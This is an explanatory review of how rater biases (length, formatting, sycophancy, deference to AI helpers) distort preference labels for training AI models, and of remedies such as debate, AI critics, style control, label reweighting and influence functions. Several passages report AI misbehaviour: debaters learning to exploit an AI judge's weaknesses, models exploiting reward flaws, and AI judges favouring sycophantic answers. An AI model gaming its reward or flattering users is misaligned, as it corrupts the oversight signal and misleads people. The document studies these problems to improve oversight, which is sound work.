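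The 2018 version is more cautious. It lists changes by the referees themselves, pressure from the league and adjustments by players as possible causes. It also describes the result as a new kind of Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that occurs because people know others are watching them.

Knowledge alone could have reduced the bias if it led referees to question calls they used to make automatically. But referees learned about the bias when millions of viewers did, and could expect researchers and journalists to count their fouls again. They also had reputations to protect, since a referee whom the public suspects of racism may suffer far more than one who makes ordinary mistakes. We cannot separate these explanations using the data because every referee learned of the bias and faced these pressures at the same time. Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling referees privately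 would have had the same effect.

What a rating programme can learn from this result depends on why the referees changed. If they changed because they learned about their bias, a private report on each team's errors might be enough. If they changed because they were being watched, the report would help only while raters believed that someone was still measuring. If they changed because they feared for their reputations, the result may not carry over to raters at all, since raters work in private and few people would be ashamed to learn that they prefer friendly answers.

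A programme could randomly divide its raters into three groups to test whether error reports help only when raters expect further checks. The first group would receive no report, the second a report on the team's past errors, and the third the same report with a promise that the programme will repeat the measurement every month and send the results to a named reviewer. The programme would measure all three groups with the same hidden gold items, including correct answers written in a friendly tone. If only the third group improves, the programme should spend its money on continued checks rather than better-written warnings.

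## Changing the task and adjusting the labels

A rating programme can also change what raters see, help them check answers, or correct the labels afterwards, rather than rely on raters to resist a bias. In one experiment, crowd workers were better at rejecting bad answers when both answers were the same length, but a separate verdict on accuracy did not help them. Debates between AI models have improved people's judgement of difficult claims, while advice from a single AI has not. Statistical corrections can remove the effect of length from a set of labels, but they may also remove some of the effect of real quality.

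### Equal length and a separate verdict on accuracy

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions, varying the length and the mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. They had 377 Mechanical Turk workers compare the versions in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees, whom they called experts, judge a sample of 200 pairs. They then turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

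Based on these ratings, crowd workers would prefer a correct answer of about 50 words to a 100-word answer with several major errors 42% of the time, counting ties as half. They would prefer the correct answer 55% of the time if both answers had 50 words, and 59% if both had 100. For experts, the figures would be 69% when the correct answer was shorter, 76% when both had 50 words, and 83% when both had 100. Both groups would therefore do better with answers of equal length, although 59% is still low when the other answer has several major errors.

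A programme can equalise length by asking the model to write to a fixed word count, or by having another model rewrite one of the answers, though the rewrite may drop a fact or add a mistake. Displaying lists and bold headings as plain text has almost no downside, but code and tables need their formatting. A model can't learn how long its answers should be from labels on pairs of equal length, so a programme could equalise only the pairs it uses to judge accuracy.

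Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table shows how often a correct 50-word answer would beat a 100-word answer with about three minor errors, such as an invented name or a wrong number.

| Judges | One overall verdict | Separate verdict on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 41% | 40% |
| Experts | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 72% |

The separate verdict made a large difference to GPT-4's judgments and almost none to people's. When GPT-4 gave one overall verdict, it sometimes mentioned an answer's errors in its explanation and still favoured that answer over a shorter correct one. Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers rarely checked the facts. A separate question about accuracy can't help someone who hasn't noticed a mistake. It might still help a rater who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds but prefers the more supportive answer.

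The layout may also have mattered, because people gave all three verdicts on one screen while GPT-4 answered three separate queries. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) compared the two layouts with people. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Lancers marked 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on five qualities, such as readability and organisation. When workers marked all five at once instead of in separate tasks, the variance between their marks for the same text was 37% lower for reviews and 28% lower for profiles.

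This suggests separate tasks reduce the halo effect. Using separate tasks also doubled the pay for each text, from $0.05 to $0.10. But the texts had no independently correct marks, so the experiment can't show that the more varied marks were more accurate. In Pulakos's experiment, error training reduced halo without bringing marks much closer to the true scores.

### Hiding the user's opinion

A programme could hide the user's opinion when raters judge accuracy. If a user said they believed antibiotics shorten a cold, the rater would see only the question "Do antibiotics shorten a cold?" and the factual part of each answer. The rater then wouldn't know which answer the user would prefer.

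None of the experiments described here measured how much hiding the user's opinion helps raters. In the earlier worked example, removing the bias towards agreement entirely raised average accuracy from 66% to 73%, which is the most that hiding the opinion could achieve. It may achieve less, because an answer that begins "You're right" reveals what the user thinks. Someone also has to rewrite each prompt or check a model's rewriting. A rater who can't see the user's mistake can't judge whether an answer corrected it tactfully, so a second rater would need to see the original message to rate helpfulness.

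### More time, better sources and deciding first

Raters who share the user's mistake need information, and finding it takes time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people far more time than most rating programmes do. Each of the 106 freelancers they hired through Upwork answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

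After this research, the freelancers were right 73–74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer unread. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The work cost $17.50 a question, about 12 times as much as the $1.50 comparison in the earlier pay example.

The result is discouraging for difficult subjects, but it may not apply to simpler ones. The researchers had reworded the questions so that raters couldn't find the answers by pasting them into a search engine, and legal or surgical sources are hard for outsiders to interpret. But a rater who wants to know whether antibiotics work on colds can find a plain statement on a health service's website. For questions like those in the experiment, a programme would probably do better to hire a specialist than to give a generalist another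 15 minutes.

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other designs that encouraged people to think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ones that showed the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. Because the main comparison combined several designs, it doesn't show how much deciding first helps by itself.

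Deciding first does not stop people from deferring to an AI when their own answer is little more than a guess. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions and then discussed them with GPT-3.5. Their first answers were right only slightly more often than chance. After the discussion, the average probability they gave to the AI's answer had risen from 53% to 81%. They moved towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

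This remedy suits overseers better than raters. A bank employee can read an applicant's records and decide on the loan before seeing the AI's recommendation, although this loses much of the time the system was meant to save. A rater's job is to judge the AI's answers, which requires reading them. The closest equivalent is for the rater to look up the user's main claim and write down whether it is true before seeing the answers.

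### AI critics

Raters who can't find a mistake themselves might recognise it if someone pointed it out. Developers can train a model to critique another model's answers, then show the critiques to raters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that such critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and computer code. But the critiques can also describe problems that don't exist.

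Invented problems matter most when the answers are usually right. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 900 out of 1,000 answers are right, it would raise 80 justified objections and 180 unjustified ones. A rater who rejected every answer the critic objected to would judge 80% of the answers correctly, while a rater who approved everything would judge 90% correctly. The critic is therefore useful only if the rater can tell which objections are sound.

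A programme can make this easier by requiring the critic to identify the sentence it objects to and link to a source. Accepting an objection should also take the rater as much work as rejecting it, since Beck and colleagues found that when one verdict requires extra work, people are more likely to choose the other.

### Debates between models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone. They usually compare debate with advice from a single AI told to argue for an assigned answer, and that answer is right about half the time.

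Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, with help from GPT-4o. They could question the models, which had relevant scientific sources to cite. Each session took about 11 minutes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took perhaps two and a half minutes to read. The study had 507 participants in five groups, and each person judged one question.

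| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing from a single adviser. The 16-point gain in the 2026 study probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing and was likely to improve somewhat anyway. With about 90 people in the group, its final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups read a debate on their question before discussing it with others. Combining all three groups gives a safer estimate, a rise from about 48% to 59%, and that final accuracy is better than guessing.

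In the COVID-19 study, debates raised accuracy by seven points both among judges with mainstream views and among sceptics. This is encouraging for rating programmes because it suggests that seeing both sides can help even people who start with a mistaken view.

Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining several people's judgements. When small groups voted after reading the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Voting is therefore the better use of extra raters, although it multiplies the cost of each label and can strengthen a bias that most raters share.

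Judges' confidence also helped identify reliable labels. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the group. A programme could keep these judges' labels and send the other questions to specialists.

A partial version of debate had a smaller benefit. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better specifically on questions the AI got wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Neither group beat the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

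### When raters trust the helper too much

A single adviser can persuade judges to abandon correct answers. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, when judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% still gave that answer at the end. Across all sessions, judges sided with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong.

A real adviser would probably be right more often than these were. If it were right 90% of the time and judges responded in the same way, they would answer correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 61% on their own. But they would still accept 63% of the adviser's mistakes. An adviser from the same developer as the model under review might also make the same mistakes as that model, and the rater would then take its agreement as confirmation.

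Help with research can also fail to improve accuracy. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were no more accurate than those who received only the answer. Experts had judged that when the answer was wrong, at least one point would probably lead a non-specialist to discover the mistake, though often most of the points would not.

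Replacing the human judge with an AI does not reliably solve the problem. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. They also describe two 2026 studies that used debate to train models. Wells and colleagues found that training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

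A programme that gives raters an AI helper should therefore include gold items that the helper gets wrong. Otherwise, a rater who copies the helper will look excellent as long as the helper is usually right.

### Subtracting style from the votes

A developer can also leave raters' work unchanged and adjust the labels. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena's rankings of models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, describes a method called style control. It adds style to the usual preference formula:

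$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, $z$ measures how much the answers differ in style, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on votes. The regression estimates the scores and $\gamma$ together from all the votes, and the site then ranks the models by $s$ alone. The full version has four style terms, for length, headings, bold text and lists.

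For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists, at 0.031. Once the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

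The same arithmetic can correct a single comparison. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a 600-word answer to a 200-word one. The difference in length divided by the total length is 400/800, or 0.5. If a typical difference in the data is 0.25, the rescaled $z$ is 2. The raters' preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and length accounts for 0.249 × 2, or 0.498. Subtracting this leaves −0.093, which reverses the result: about 48% of raters would prefer the longer answer if length had no effect.

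Whether it should have done so depends on why raters prefer long answers. If half of the length effect comes from longer answers explaining more, the developer should subtract only 0.249. That leaves 0.156, and the longer answer still wins with 54%. The developer can't tell from the votes which correction is right. LMSYS acknowledges that setting out the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, and suggests randomised trials to separate the two effects.

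The correction also requires someone to measure the feature, and recognising flattery is harder than counting words. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone, using a language model to classify each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the regression controlled for length and formatting, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral.

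Even a perfect measure of tone would miss much sycophancy, because an answer can accept the false claim about antibiotics in a calm, neutral tone. Cheerful answers can also correct the claim. To adjust for unjustified agreement, the developer needs to know whether the user was right, and could then simply label the correct answer as better.

Style control was designed to rank models, but a developer could add the same length term when training a reward model and leave it out when scoring new answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models on extra pairs that discouraged them from rewarding irrelevant features.

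### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

Style control subtracts the same amount for a given difference in style, even from raters who had good reasons for their choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes judging each label separately. A language model reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a bias. The label then receives a weight between 0 and 1:

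$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold θ is the probability at which the weight $w$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. In training, $w$ multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores in the preference formula, so a label with a low weight has little effect on the reward model.

With θ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, a label with a 90% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.018, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.982. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the right one, a majority vote would pick the biased answer. With these weights, the three biased labels add up to only about 0.05, so the correct label outweighs them by roughly 18 to 1.

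The main experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to bring out textbook biases, such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers created the labels themselves, favoring the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model, Mistral 7B, chose the right answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with equal weights cut this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%.

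The size of this gain depended on how accurately the AI judge detected each type of bias. For the 21 types it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the new weights improved the trained model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with equal weights. For the four types where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed about 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias, because on some types it systematically picked the wrong response as the biased one.

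The experiment used no human raters, and the biases it tested did not include flattery or length. Flattery would be a harder test, since the commercial AI judges in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually preferred sycophantic answers. A judge with that preference may fail to detect the same bias in a rater. The experiment also compared the new weights only with fixed or random ones. If an AI judge can tell which of two answers is biased, a developer could use its judgment as the label instead. The experiment doesn't show that weighting human labels works better than this.

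The method also overrides people's stated preferences, which the paper recognises as a risk of paternalism. Overriding them is easier to defend when one answer is factually wrong than when a rater prefers a warmer answer.

### Finding the labels that do the damage

Influence functions offer a way to find biased labels without asking an AI judge about each one. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The developer first collects a small set of trusted comparisons, then calculates each ordinary label's effect on the reward model's error on that set:

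$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The last term, $\nabla \ell_i$, is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the model's error on label *i*, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the same for the trusted set. The formula has a minus sign because training on a label moves the parameters the opposite way, to reduce the error. The matrix $H$ describes how the training error curves around its minimum, which determines how far the parameters would move. If the result is positive, giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons, so the label is worth rechecking.

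To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and reversed some of the labels. In one version, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. Given a random pair of one reversed and one untouched label, the method ranks the reversed one as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods scored about 60%.

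They then applied it to the original labels, using a trusted set of helpful, concise answers to look for a bias towards longer answers. People reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 chosen at random.

| Labels reviewed | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The list of 100 suspicious labels is much more useful for choosing which labels people should check again than for correcting labels automatically. Reversing all 100 would correct 47 and spoil 38, which is hardly worth doing. A reviewer could find those 47 mistakes by checking the 100 labels, but would have to check about 360 random labels to find as many.

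Some of the 38 correct labels may have looked suspicious because the researchers chose a trusted set in which the better answer was always concise. A label that rightly favoured a long answer could therefore appear harmful. A more varied set would be fairer to long answers, but Min and colleagues found it was worse at detecting the bias. The trusted comparisons also have to resemble the rest of the data. When they came from a different dataset, the method ranked a reversed label as more suspicious only 62% of the time.

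The cost is modest for a company that already trains reward models. Most of the computing is a single pass through the data, which took about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the reversed labels. The greater expense is paying people who can tell whether a suspicious label is wrong. If they share the original raters' preference for long answers, they will approve the same mistakes, so for factual questions they should check answers against a source.
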